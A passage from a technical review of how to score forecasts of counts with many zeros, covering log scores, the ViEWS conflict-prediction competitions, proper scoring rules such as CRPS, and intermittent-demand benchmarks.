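The choice of unit can also change which method scores better. Suppose a server has no failed requests in one hour and 400 in the next. Method A forecasts 4 and 320, and method B forecasts 0 and 160.

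| Requests recorded in | RMSLE of method A | RMSLE of method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 1.15 | 0.65 | B |
| Tens | 0.28 | 0.62 | A |
| Thousands | 0.04 | 0.13 | A |

When counts are measured in single requests, method A loses because it predicted four failures in the quiet hour that did not happen, even though method B missed 240 failures in the busy hour. Method A wins once the constant exceeds about 2.8 requests.

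As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues say that the constant a makes little difference to outcomes above 5a and almost none to those above 50a. They suggest plotting the scores under several constants and picking one that gives small and large outcomes the weight the user wants. For an operator who doesn't care whether an hour has zero failures or five, a constant of 10 makes more sense than 1. The evaluator should fix the constant before seeing the results and report it with its unit.

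### Point forecasts and whole distributions

The lower target is a problem for point forecasts of the mean but not for quantile forecasts, because taking logarithms preserves order. The 90% quantile of demand is 19.6, so the 90% quantile of log(1 + demand) is log(20.6).

Predictive distributions don't have this problem either. The true distribution of demand determines the true distribution of log(1 + demand), so a metric that is proper on one scale, meaning that it rewards reporting the true distribution, is also proper on the other. The forecaster can submit the same distribution under both, and the planner can still calculate the mean of 6.6 from it. Changing the scale does change how heavily the metric penalizes each kind of mistake, so imperfect forecasts may rank differently.

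Taking logarithms after scoring, instead of before, rewards overconfidence. Bosse and colleagues drew outcomes from a lognormal distribution with log standard deviation 1 and scored forecasts that assumed different values. The CRPS was lowest for the correct value of 1, both on raw outcomes and on their logarithms. When they calculated the CRPS on raw outcomes and then took the logarithm of the score, a forecast with 0.9, which is too narrow, did best.

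A transformation must also use only information known when the forecast is made. Dividing forecasts and outcomes by last week's count is allowed, but dividing them by the count being forecast can make the metric improper.

### The case for logarithms in epidemics

Bosse and colleagues argue that logarithms suit epidemics particularly well because infections multiply. If cases start at y₀ and grow at an average rate r, they reach y₀e^(rt) after time t. A forecaster who expects the rate r̂ then has a log error of

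|log(y₀e^(r̂t)) − log(y₀e^(rt))| = t · |r̂ − r|

so the log error measures how well the forecaster judged the growth rate. Raw errors do this unevenly. Two weeks ahead, putting the daily growth rate 5 percentage points too low produces only half the absolute error of putting it 5 points too high. On the log scale, both mistakes cost 0.7.

They also argue that taking logarithms evens out the weight of each place and week in the average score. For a correct, roughly normal predictive distribution, the expected CRPS is the standard deviation divided by √π, so large countries dominate the average if the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. Taking logarithms turns the standard deviation into approximately its ratio to the mean, which in this case is the same everywhere. For counts whose variance is proportional to the mean, such as Poisson counts, taking the square root rather than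 the logarithm makes the standard deviation roughly constant.

These approximations require a narrow distribution, which a series with many zeros doesn't have. For a Poisson count scored on log(1 + y), the expected CRPS of the correct distribution is about 0.06 when the mean is 0.1, 0.28 when it is 2, and 0.06 when it is 100. So a region that averages two cases a week would count nearly five times as much as one that averages a hundred.

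Bosse and colleagues compared scores on raw counts with scores on log(1 + y), using weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They scored seven models in 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, so they used the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS from quantiles.

Taking logarithms made the weights more even, but not equal. The expected scores for case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of about two on the log scale and more than ten on the square-root scale.

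For a single place and week, the models mostly ranked the same on the raw and log scales. Their rankings by average score changed noticeably, because different weeks dominated the average on each scale. Models scored worst on raw counts when they predicted further growth after a peak had passed, and on the log scale they also scored badly when they missed the start of a wave while numbers were low. The hub's ensemble, which combines the submitted models, ranked first on both scales. One model that often predicted too high did better on the log scale.

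The hub's simple baseline got worse because it often put substantial probability on zero. An interval from 0 to 10,000 cases is as wide as one from 5,000 to 15,000, but after adding 1 and taking logarithms, the first is 9.2 wide and the second 1.1. Adding 10 instead, one of the remedies Bosse and colleagues suggest, narrows the first interval to 6.9. That interval arguably deserves a penalty in a country with thousands of cases a week, but for a spare part that is usually not ordered at all, putting most of the probability on zero is correct.

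Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies, and a small number of extremely poor forecasts that would have dominated the averages. They say a normal evaluation should keep such forecasts. They recommend using log scores alongside raw ones rather than replacing them, partly because some users rightly care most about the places with the most cases.

### How forecasters have used log scores since

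The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has reported both kinds of score for its influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found the same top five models on both scales in each season. For lower-ranked models, the scale could make a large difference. In 2022–23, one model's WIS on raw counts was 1.88 times the baseline's, the worst of the 18 models compared, but on logarithms its ratio was 0.82, better than the baseline. The model most likely made large errors when admissions were high but did well in relative terms elsewhere. A hospital planning beds for the peak should prefer the raw score.

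Other evaluations mainly report log-scale scores. *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* added 1 to county case counts and took logarithms before calculating the WIS, so that high forecasts would not automatically produce high scores. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* treats the CRPS of log(y + 1) as a probabilistic relative error.

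*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores raw counts rather than logarithms or changes. It compares 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets using MAE, RMSE, MASE and sMAPE. The sparsest datasets are about 75% zeros, and for three datasets it leaves out MASE or sMAPE because zeros in the test period made them unstable. A log score would have stayed finite on those three, but the ranking of models would have depended on the constant added to the counts before taking logs.

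### The first ViEWS competition

Conflict researchers have gone a step further and scored changes in logarithms. ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. In 2020 its team invited researchers to predict how monthly deaths from fighting that involves a state would change across Africa. As Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022) describe in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, 15 teams submitted 17 entries, some for whole countries and some for grid cells about 55 kilometres across. The quantity to predict was

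D = log(Yₜ + 1) − log(Yₜ₋ₛ + 1)

where Yₜ is the number of deaths in month t and s is the lead time, from two to seven months. The organizers had found that existing systems recognized ongoing wars but were surprised when violence rose or fell. They chose logarithms so that a rise from 100 deaths to 270 would count about the same as one from 1,000 to 2,700.

The constant creates odd equivalences here too. The first death in a peaceful country is a change of 0.69, the same as a rise from 100 deaths to 201. A rise from 0 deaths to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 120, so the outbreak of a conflict can count the same as the escalation of an existing one.

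Scoring changes instead of levels makes no difference to squared error. The forecaster already knows Yₜ₋ₛ, so its logarithm cancels out of the difference between the actual and forecast changes. The competition's mean squared error was therefore the squared log error of monthly deaths, which also favors forecasts below the expected number. Suppose a country had 100 deaths and will next have either 10 or 1,000, with equal probability. The best forecast under this metric is a log change of 0.04, or about 104 deaths, but the expected number of deaths is 505.

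### TADDA and the forecast of no change

The organizers also wanted to reward forecasts that got the direction right. For this they designed a metric called targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation (TADDA). If f is the forecast change and d the actual one, the main version is

TADDA = |f − d| + penalty

The penalty applies only if f and d lie on opposite sides of a tolerance band from −ε to ε. It equals the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band, |f| − ε. The competition set ε to 0.048, a change of about 5%. If a model forecasts a rise of 0.5 and deaths fall by 0.5, it scores 1 for the distance and 0.452 for the wrong direction, or 1.452 in total. A forecast of no change would score 0.5.

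TADDA is meant to reward forecasts that get the direction of change right, but at the country level no entry scored better than a baseline that always predicted no change. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*. In the main test period, January 2017 to December 2019, 72% of the actual country-level changes were exactly zero. This favoured the no-change forecast, though mostly in a way that absolute error would too. A forecast of zero also lies inside the tolerance band, so it never incurs TADDA's penalty for predicting the wrong direction, however large the change it misses.

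To see the incentive more exactly, take a forecast f above ε and raise it by a small amount δ. The expected score changes by

δ × [P(D ≤ f) − P(D > f) + P(D < −ε)]

The first two terms come from absolute error, and the third is the risk of a larger penalty. A forecaster who sees a 55% chance of a rise above ε and a 20% chance of a fall below −ε should forecast exactly 0.048, whether the likely rise is 10% or tenfold. With the same chance of a fall, a higher forecast has a better expected score only if the chance of a rise exceeds 60%. At 70%, the best forecast is the 40% quantile, which is still below the median. If neither a rise nor a fall has a probability above one half, the best forecast is the median, which lies within the band.

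Bracher and colleagues calculated the expected scores for a moderately lopsided distribution of changes with no concentration at zero. Bold marks the best score in each column:

| Forecast | Value | Squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.167 | **0.060** | 0.219 |
| Median | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.207 |
| Best forecast under TADDA | 0.060 | 0.071 | **0.200** |
| No change | 0 | 0.088 | 0.216 |

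Even here, a forecast of no change scores better under TADDA than a forecast of the true mean. Many teams had optimized their models for squared error, which the organizers had announced as the main metric, so those models were built to forecast means.

The independent scoring committee judged accuracy by squared error instead of TADDA. It wrote that under the chosen settings "no model can outperform the no-change model", and it did not want to favour models that merely came close to predicting no change. The decision also matched what entrants had been told to expect.

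The committee's statement about TADDA was too strong, as Bracher and colleagues showed with a very simple model. They treated the deaths in each of the last nine available months as equally likely to occur again, which gave a predictive distribution for the change. From it they took either the mean or the best forecast under TADDA. These are the average scores for African countries from 2017 to 2019:

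| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of competition entries | **0.559** | 0.385 |
| Nine-month model, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Nine-month model, best forecast under TADDA | 0.662 | **0.363** |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The nine-month model beat the no-change forecast at every lead time when its forecasts were chosen to optimize TADDA, although 79% of those forecasts were zero. With windows of three to seven months, even the mean forecasts scored slightly better than no change, so a model could beat no change with forecasts aimed at squared error. Still, the choice of which number to report mattered more than the choice of model. A crude average of recent months came close to the ensemble on squared error, and the same crude model beat the ensemble on TADDA.

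Squared error was the better choice for the competition, but it did not solve the problem of zeros. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi report that one team forecasting grid cells had a higher squared error than a forecast of no change. The team still preferred its model because it was better at identifying places where violence changed, although it also produced more false alarms. When nearly every cell stays at zero, the mean change is close to zero, and identifying the few exceptions improves a model's score only a little.

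Bracher and colleagues suggest judging the size and direction of a change separately. The evaluator can score the forecast change by squared or absolute error, and ask for the probability of a rise as a second forecast with its own metric. An early-warning team could then see whether a model predicts a rise even if it misjudges the size. Bracher and colleagues also recommend collecting whole predictive distributions. The later competition described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (2025) collected them for the number of deaths itself.

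## Scoring the whole predicted distribution

The planner in the running example needs to know how often a month passes without demand (60% of the time), how large a typical order is (10 units) and how often demand exceeds a stock of 20 units (just under 10% of months). The predictive distribution provides all three figures, which no point forecast can do. Distributions with the same mean can also lead to very different decisions. In an example adapted from Hegre and colleagues, a 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both have a mean of 1.2, but only the second indicates a risk of large-scale violence.

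Write S(P, y) for the score of the predictive distribution P when the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for its expected value when outcomes follow the distribution Q. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it, a scoring rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if only P = Q reaches the minimum. A forecaster who believes Q then can't do better than to report Q, and no longer has to guess whether the evaluator wants a mean or a median.

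Some natural-looking metrics fail this test. Suppose forecasters predict whether demand will occur and earn points equal to the probability they gave to what happened. In the running example, a forecaster who gives probability p to a month without demand expects 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) points. This is highest at p = 1, so forecasters score better on average by saying zero demand is certain than by giving the correct probability of 60%.

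A proper scoring rule guarantees only that no forecast beats the true distribution in the long run. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. All real forecasts are imperfect, so the choice of rule still matters.

### Brier score

The Brier score judges the probability of a yes-or-no event, here whether there is any demand. If p is the forecast probability of demand, and o is 1 when demand occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

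(p − o)²

If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p = q. In the running example, forecasting the correct probability of 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for forecasting zero demand with certainty and 0.60 for forecasting some demand with certainty.

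The Brier score for whether demand occurs never exceeds 1 and treats an order for 1,000 units the same as an order for one. Large orders therefore can't dominate it, however heavy the tail, but it doesn't measure whether the forecaster got the sizes right. When demand is rare, it also gives the correct probability only a slightly better score than a forecast of zero. If demand occurs at random in 1% of periods, always forecasting 1% scores 0.0099 on average, while always forecasting zero scores 0.0100.

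### Quantile scores and the levels where zero is correct

An evaluator can judge a distribution with the quantile score by scoring several of its quantiles and averaging the results. At level τ, a quantile forecast of f receives a penalty of (1 − τ)f when the outcome is zero. When the outcome is extreme, the penalty grows by τ for each extra unit.

The table compares the correct quantiles in the running example with a forecast of zero at every level.

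| Level | Correct quantile | Its expected score | Expected score of zero | Improvement over zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 | None |
| 50% | 0 | 3.30 | 3.30 | None |
| 75% | 7.3 | 4.33 | 4.95 | 12% |
| 90% | 19.6 | 3.48 | 5.94 | 41% |
| 99% | 71.0 | 1.05 | 6.53 | 84% |

The correct quantile is zero up to the 60% level, so scores at those levels can't distinguish a perfect forecast from one that rules out any demand. Recent studies therefore leave out low levels. In the *fable.intermittent* benchmark, Damato and colleagues dropped four levels between 0.5% and 25% because most models forecast zero there for most series. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) also starts at the median.

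Dropping the low levels can hide bad models. In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) kept the 10% level in a comparison that includes Carparts, a collection of monthly car-part sales. At that level, the all-zero forecast and the best model both scored 0.075. AutoARIMA scored 0.150, and iETS, which smooths the occurrence and size of demand separately, scored 0.272. Both must have forecast nonzero 10% quantiles for many parts.

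On very sparse data, zero can be the correct quantile far above the median. Bai and Chu's comparison shows this for the Royal Air Force parts (RAF), where 92% of the test outcomes were zero, and for Carparts, where 80% were. EBB is their own model, which combines each part's history with information from other parts. TweedieGP fits a separate model to each part. These are average quantile scores, scaled by each series, with forecasts updated every month:

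| Level | RAF, all zero | RAF, EBB | RAF, TweedieGP | Carparts, all zero | Carparts, EBB | Carparts, TweedieGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 25% | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.188 |
| 50% | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.270 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.375 |
| 75% | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.560 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.480 | 0.486 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.458 | 0.433 |
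| Average | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.315 | 0.312 |

On Carparts, the all-zero forecast matches the other methods only up to the median. On the RAF parts, it matches or beats them up to and including the 90% level, and its average score is the lowest of any method in the comparison. From the 95% level on, it does worse than every method that forecasts positive demand. Bai and Chu sensibly list it only as an unranked reference, but the result also means that their average is little help in choosing a method for the RAF parts. For such parts, the evaluator should include levels well above the share of zeros, which are also the levels that matter to a planner who wants to run out in no more than one month in fifty.

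### Interval score

The interval score judges a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − a. For a central interval from L to U it is

(U − L) + (2/a) × (L − y) if y < L, or + (2/a) × (y − U) if y > U

With a 90% interval, a is 0.1, and each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. If the outcome falls inside, the score is just the interval's width. The interval score equals 2/a times the sum of the quantile scores of the two ends, so it is proper for those two quantiles but does not assess the rest of the distribution.

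In the running example, the correct 90% interval runs from 0 to 31.6 and has an expected score of 58. Forecasting zero with certainty, treated as an interval of zero width, has an expected score of 132. In a month without demand, the correct interval receives a penalty of 31.6 and the zero forecast receives none. An extreme order quickly reverses this ranking, but it also makes the average score very unstable, since each unit above the interval adds 20.

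Once more than 95% of outcomes are zero, the correct 90% interval runs from 0 to 0. The correct distribution then gets the same interval score as a forecast that assigns zero a probability of 100%. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the interval, is even less informative. On the RAF parts, the all-zero forecast's interval covered 92% of outcomes against a target of 80%, but it covered none of the months with demand.

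### Continuous ranked probability score

Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1(y ≤ x))² dx

where 1(y ≤ x) is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For each x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x". The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold. It also equals twice the average quantile score over all levels, and a third form is often the easiest to calculate:

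CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The CRPS is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. For a point forecast the second term is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error. Evaluators can therefore compare point forecasts and distributions on one scale, in the units of the data.

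The table gives the expected CRPS of five forecasts in the running example.

| Forecast | Months without demand | Months with demand | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 1.27 | 11.43 | 5.33 |
| Zero with probability 0.6, otherwise exactly 10 | 1.60 | 12.00 | 5.76 |
| Certainty of zero | 0 | 16.49 | 6.60 |
| Poisson distribution with mean 6.6 | 5.16 | 10.69 | 7.37 |
| Certainty of 6.6, the mean | 6.60 | 11.78 | 8.67 |

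To see why the certain zero beats the certain mean, apply the Brier decomposition at every threshold. If G is the true distribution, a forecast F has an expected CRPS that exceeds the best possible one by

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

For any x between 0 and 6.6, the true probability that demand is at or below x is between 60% and 74%. The certain zero forecast puts this probability at 100%, which is 26 to 40 percentage points too high, while the certain mean forecast puts it at 0%, which is 60 to 74 points too low. Above 6.6, both forecasts put it at 100% and are equally wrong. The excess is therefore 1.27 for the certain zero and 3.34 for the certain mean.

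Turning a point forecast into a distribution by assuming a standard shape can score badly. The Poisson forecast has the right mean, but it gives a month without demand a probability of 0.1% instead of 60%, and its CRPS is worse than that of the certain zero. The forecast in the second row rules out any order above 10 units, yet its CRPS is only 8% above the best possible. Most of the score here depends on getting the zeros right, so a good CRPS is weak evidence that the tail is right. Evaluators can give the tail more weight, as the next section explains.

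For very large outcomes, the CRPS grows by one for each extra unit. On an order for 1,000 units, the true distribution scores 988 and the certain zero scores 1,000. A single large order can therefore dominate both forecasts' average scores in a short test, but their scores on that order never differ by more than 12.

Waghmare and Ziegel define the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean. If the outcome's tail exponent α is at or below 1, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS. Averaging the CRPS across series also gives volatile series more weight. A part with orders ten times as large counts ten times as much unless the evaluator rescales the scores. For the same reason, Hegre and colleagues warn against comparing CRPS values from different test samples.

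### Logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, which meteorologists call the ignorance score, is

−log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome. With natural logarithms, the true distribution in the running example scores −log 0.6 = 0.51 in a month without demand. The certain zero scores a perfect 0 in those months and infinity in the first month with an order. No later success can bring its average back down.

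The logarithmic score grows with extreme outcomes at a rate that depends on the forecast's tail. For an order of 1,000 units, the true distribution scores about 19, while a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation scores about 1,960 because its density falls so fast. With a power-law tail, the score grows only with the logarithm of the outcome. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes thin tails far more than the CRPS does, but one extreme outcome can decide the comparison.

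Unlike the CRPS, the logarithmic score does not reward near misses. When demand is 9, a forecast of "zero or exactly 10" does well on the CRPS but gets an infinite logarithmic score.

Logarithmic scores aren't comparable between forecasts that use a point mass and forecasts that use a density, because a probability can't exceed 1 but a density can. Suppose a forecaster replaces a 60% probability of exactly zero with a bell curve centered on zero, with the same total probability and a standard deviation of 0.001 units. The density at zero is then about 239, and the score in a month without demand improves from 0.51 to −5.5, although the two forecasts are practically identical. Narrowing the curve further improves the score without limit.

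Waghmare and Ziegel's definition avoids this by measuring every forecast's density relative to the same chosen measure. For a series with zeros, the natural choice is to use the probability at zero and the density elsewhere. A forecast that gives no probability to exactly zero then gets an infinite score whenever the outcome is zero. If demand comes in whole units, a less severe option is to convert every forecast to probabilities of whole numbers, for example by assigning all the probability between 6.5 and 7.5 to 7.

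| Scoring rule | Score when the outcome is zero | Growth with an extreme outcome | α needed for a finite expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for any demand | p² | None, at most 1 | Any |
| Quantile score | (1 − τ) times the quantile | τ per unit | Above 1 |
| 90% interval score, with L = 0 | Width of the interval | 20 per unit | Above 1 |
| CRPS | Area under (1 − F(x))² | 1 per unit | Above 1 |
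| Logarithmic score | −log of the probability of zero | Set by the forecast's tail | Depends on the forecast |

### The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge

The second VIEWS competition used three of these rules to score forecasts of data with both problems. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, which predicted the number of deaths each month in conflicts that involve a state, either for every country or for grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. Deaths were zero in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months. The teams forecast July 2024 to June 2025 using data through April 2024, and each year from 2018 to 2023 using data through the previous October.

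The organizers dropped the logarithms used in the first competition because they considered it arbitrary to add 1 before taking logs, and thought that raw counts would reward models that "inch up away from 0". Teams submitted either 15 to 1,000 draws from their predictive distribution or a point forecast, which the organizers turned into a Poisson distribution. They warned that this conversion probably understated the uncertainty.

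The CRPS was the main metric. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasts. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. The second gives equal chances of no deaths and 120 deaths. If one month has no deaths and another has 101, the first forecast has an average CRPS of 41.4 and the second has 30, so the less confident forecast scores better. But this example makes months with deaths as common as months without. If 87% of months had no deaths, as in the country data, the first forecast would average 11.5 and the second would still average 30.

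The two secondary metrics were the interval score for 90% intervals and a modified ignorance score. The ordinary ignorance score would often have been infinite, because even 1,000 draws leave most death tolls without a single draw. The organizers therefore converted the draws in three steps:

1. They resampled each forecast to exactly 1,000 draws.
2. They sorted the draws into eleven bins. Zero had a bin of its own, the next nine bins ended at 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 deaths, and the last bin held everything higher.
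3. They added one artificial draw to each bin, for a total of 1,011.

If k of the original 1,000 draws fall in the same bin as the outcome, the score is −log₂((k + 1)/1011). A forecast whose draws are all zero scores 0.014 when it is right and 9.98, the maximum, when it is wrong.

The added draws make the score slightly improper. If a bin has true probability p, the best number of draws to put in it is 1011p − 1 instead of 1000p, as long as that isn't negative. The difference is at most ten draws in a thousand, so forecasters have little to gain from gaming it. The bins matter more, because a forecaster gets the same score for 1,100 deaths as for 50,000. Resampling can also introduce errors. In an example from the organizers' preprint, it raises the share of zeros from 50% (three of six draws) to 53%.

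The organizers scored several simple benchmarks on the six earlier years. "Conflictology" treats the last twelve available monthly death tolls as equally likely to recur, and a version for grid cells adds the tolls of neighbouring cells. "Last value" uses a Poisson distribution around the latest toll. "Twenty-year history" draws from the previous 240 months. The table gives six-year averages:

| Benchmark | Countries, CRPS | Countries, ignorance | Countries, interval score | Cells, CRPS | Cells, ignorance |
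|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 56.84 | 1.59 | 1,137 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Last value | 158.16 | 1.14 | 3,137 | 2.15 | 0.13 |
| Twenty-year history | 56.17 | 1.14 | 1,101 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Conflictology | 49.36 | 0.65 | 874 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Conflictology with neighbours | | | | 0.45 | 0.09 |

For countries, conflictology is best on all three metrics. Its ignorance score is 59% lower than the zero forecast's, but its CRPS is only 13% lower, because a few very deadly wars dominate the CRPS. The years 2021 and 2022 account for 61% of the zero forecast's total CRPS over six years. In 2022, the zero forecast had a lower CRPS than conflictology (121 versus 124).

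The last-value benchmark shows how much a single year can matter. Its CRPS for 2023 was 679, compared with 54 for the zero forecast, because it extended the tolls of October 2022 through the whole of 2023. The average toll that October must therefore have been more than ten times the 2023 average. Without 2023, its average CRPS would have been lower than the zero forecast's (54.0 against 57.5). Its ignorance score was better than the zero forecast's in every year, because that score caps the penalty for a bad miss.

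For grid cells, the zero forecast is very hard to beat. Conflictology with neighbours has the same CRPS to two decimals and an interval score only 4% lower (8.61 against 8.98), although the preprint describes it as considerably better. Only the ignorance score clearly separates conflictology from the zero forecast. Twenty-year history has exactly the same interval score as the zero forecast, as we should expect when far more than 95% of past values are zero, because its 90% interval then normally runs from 0 to 0.

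*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) presents one of the entries for grid cells and uses these benchmarks and the same bins. In February 2025, partway through the real forecasting period, conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid cells, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge. A model that moves countries between observed states of conflict followed closely for countries, and the *Forests* models were next for grid cells.

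A list of twelve recent values was therefore ahead of every entry, including models trained on millions of newspaper articles. The standings covered only part of the year, and one new war could have changed the CRPS ranking. The organizers had added conflictology late, at the scoring committee's suggestion, although Drauz and Becker's team had entered a model based on the same idea from the start.

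### Benchmarks of intermittent demand in 2026

In the *fable.intermittent* benchmark, Damato and colleagues tested eleven models on four datasets and found no overall winner. Simple distributions fitted to all past values were hard to beat on RMSSE and the central quantiles, especially for short or very sparse histories. Two exponential smoothing models were the most reliable across metrics. One uses a negative binomial distribution. The other, TWEES, which they introduced in the benchmark, uses a Tweedie distribution, which has a point mass at zero and a long upper tail.

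The results for daily sales of 280 Walmart products show how much the ranking depends on the quantile level. These are scaled quantile scores, with ranks among the eleven models:

| Model | 50% level | 97.5% level | 99.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian negative binomial | 0.568 (1st) | 0.289 (8th) | 0.143 (8th) |
| TWEES | 0.570 (2nd) | 0.239 (2nd) | 0.084 (5th) |
| Bootstrap of demand sizes and intervals | 0.605 (6th) | 0.235 (1st) | 0.071 (1st) |
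| All past values, equally likely | 0.631 (8th) | 0.276 (6th) | 0.078 (2nd) |

The best model at the median has twice the score of the best model at the 99.5% level. A retailer should therefore choose the level that matches its stock policy before comparing models, since an average over levels could favour a model that is poor at that level.

On the RAF parts, seven of the eleven models have the same score at the median, 0.316, presumably because they all forecast zero. At the 99.5% level, their scores range from 0.209 to 0.241. MARWAL, a model with a normal distribution, nearly ties for the best RMSSE but scores 0.536 at the median. The mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, so a model that uses one and forecasts the mean well will forecast too high a median on such data.

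The other 2026 benchmark, by Damato and colleagues, covers more than 40,000 series in five datasets. It compares local models, each trained on one series, with global models, each trained on a whole dataset. TiDE, a fairly simple neural network, was the best global model overall and generally beat the local models at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. Larger networks took longer to run and were usually less accurate, although the study mostly used default settings and more tuning might have helped them. Among the distributions tested with TiDE, the Tweedie did best at the 99% level on four of the five datasets. At lower levels, the differences were small or varied between datasets.

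The RAF parts were an exception here too. The quantiles of each part's own history gave the best forecasts at the 80% and 90% levels. Most of these parts have so many zeros that the correct forecast at those levels is zero or close to it, so methods score well mainly by reliably forecasting zero. At the 99% level, even the best local model's loss in the test period was 2.1 times the loss of the historical quantiles on the training data. Each part had only 72 months of training data, so its historical 99% quantile depended almost entirely on its one or two largest orders.

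## Judging forecasts of rare extreme outcomes

Judging forecasters only on the months when demand turned out to be extreme favours those who always predict extreme demand. A planner may be drawn to this test after a huge order empties the shelf, because they will want to know which forecaster predicted it.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a customer orders 100 units of a part in one month out of ten, at random, and nothing in the other months. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of an order every month. An alarmist declares every month that an order for 100 units is certain. These are their CRPS values:

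| Forecast | Months without an order | Months with an order | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100 units | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Certainty of 100 units | 100 | 0 | 90 |

The alarmist's forecasts are perfect in the months with an order, when the honest forecaster looks incompetent, but over all months the alarmist's score is ten times worse than the honest forecaster's. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. The public mostly asks about forecasts after a catastrophe, so a forecaster who expects to be judged at that point has a reason to exaggerate.

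Scoring only the largest outcomes can favor a forecaster who just adds a constant to a good forecast. Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes whose mean changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the mean and reports it, while an "extremist" reports the mean plus 2.5. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean absolute error is 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, it is 1.35 for the first forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist. The ranking reverses only when outcomes are hard to predict. If the forecaster's information nearly determines the outcome, scoring only the largest outcomes still ranks the two correctly.

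Scoring only the outcomes above a threshold gives all the others a weight of zero. By Gneiting's result on weighted metrics, the forecast that scores best is then the distribution of the selected outcomes. For the spare part in the running example, a forecaster judged only on months with demand above 20 would score best by reporting, every month, a distribution that starts at 20 and averages 41.9 units. The correct mean of 6.6 would look 35 units too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns retailers about a less obvious version, where an analyst groups forecasts by how much actually sold and even a well-calibrated forecast looks too low in the top group.

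Model training can introduce the same mistake. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) trained a model of British wind speeds using a weighting scheme from earlier work on rainfall, so that errors counted for more when the observed wind was strong. On the strongest winds in the test data, the model's CRPS was 26.3% better than that of a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But its Brier score for whether strong wind would occur, calculated on all the data, was 18% worse, because it predicted strong wind far too often.

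Selecting cases by the forecast is safe, because the forecaster can't know the outcome when making it. For example, a planner can examine all the months in which either of two forecasters gave at least a 15% chance of demand above 20.

### Threshold-weighted CRPS

To emphasise extremes without this bias, the evaluator can put the weight on the thresholds inside the CRPS and still score every month. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

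twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) · (F(x) − 1(y ≤ x))² dx

where w is never negative. Each threshold x still contributes a Brier score, now multiplied by a weight that does not depend on what happened. The true distribution minimizes the expected Brier score at every threshold, so it also minimizes any weighted sum of them. The metric is therefore proper.

The simplest weight is 1 at or above some threshold t and 0 below it. For the customer who orders 100 units, with t = 20, the honest forecaster puts the probability of demand at or below x at 0.9 for every x between 20 and 100. The score is 80 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.8 in a month without an order and 80 × 0.9² = 64.8 in a month with one, so the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 64.8 = 7.2. The alarmist scores 80 in a month without an order and 0 in a month with one, for an average of 72.

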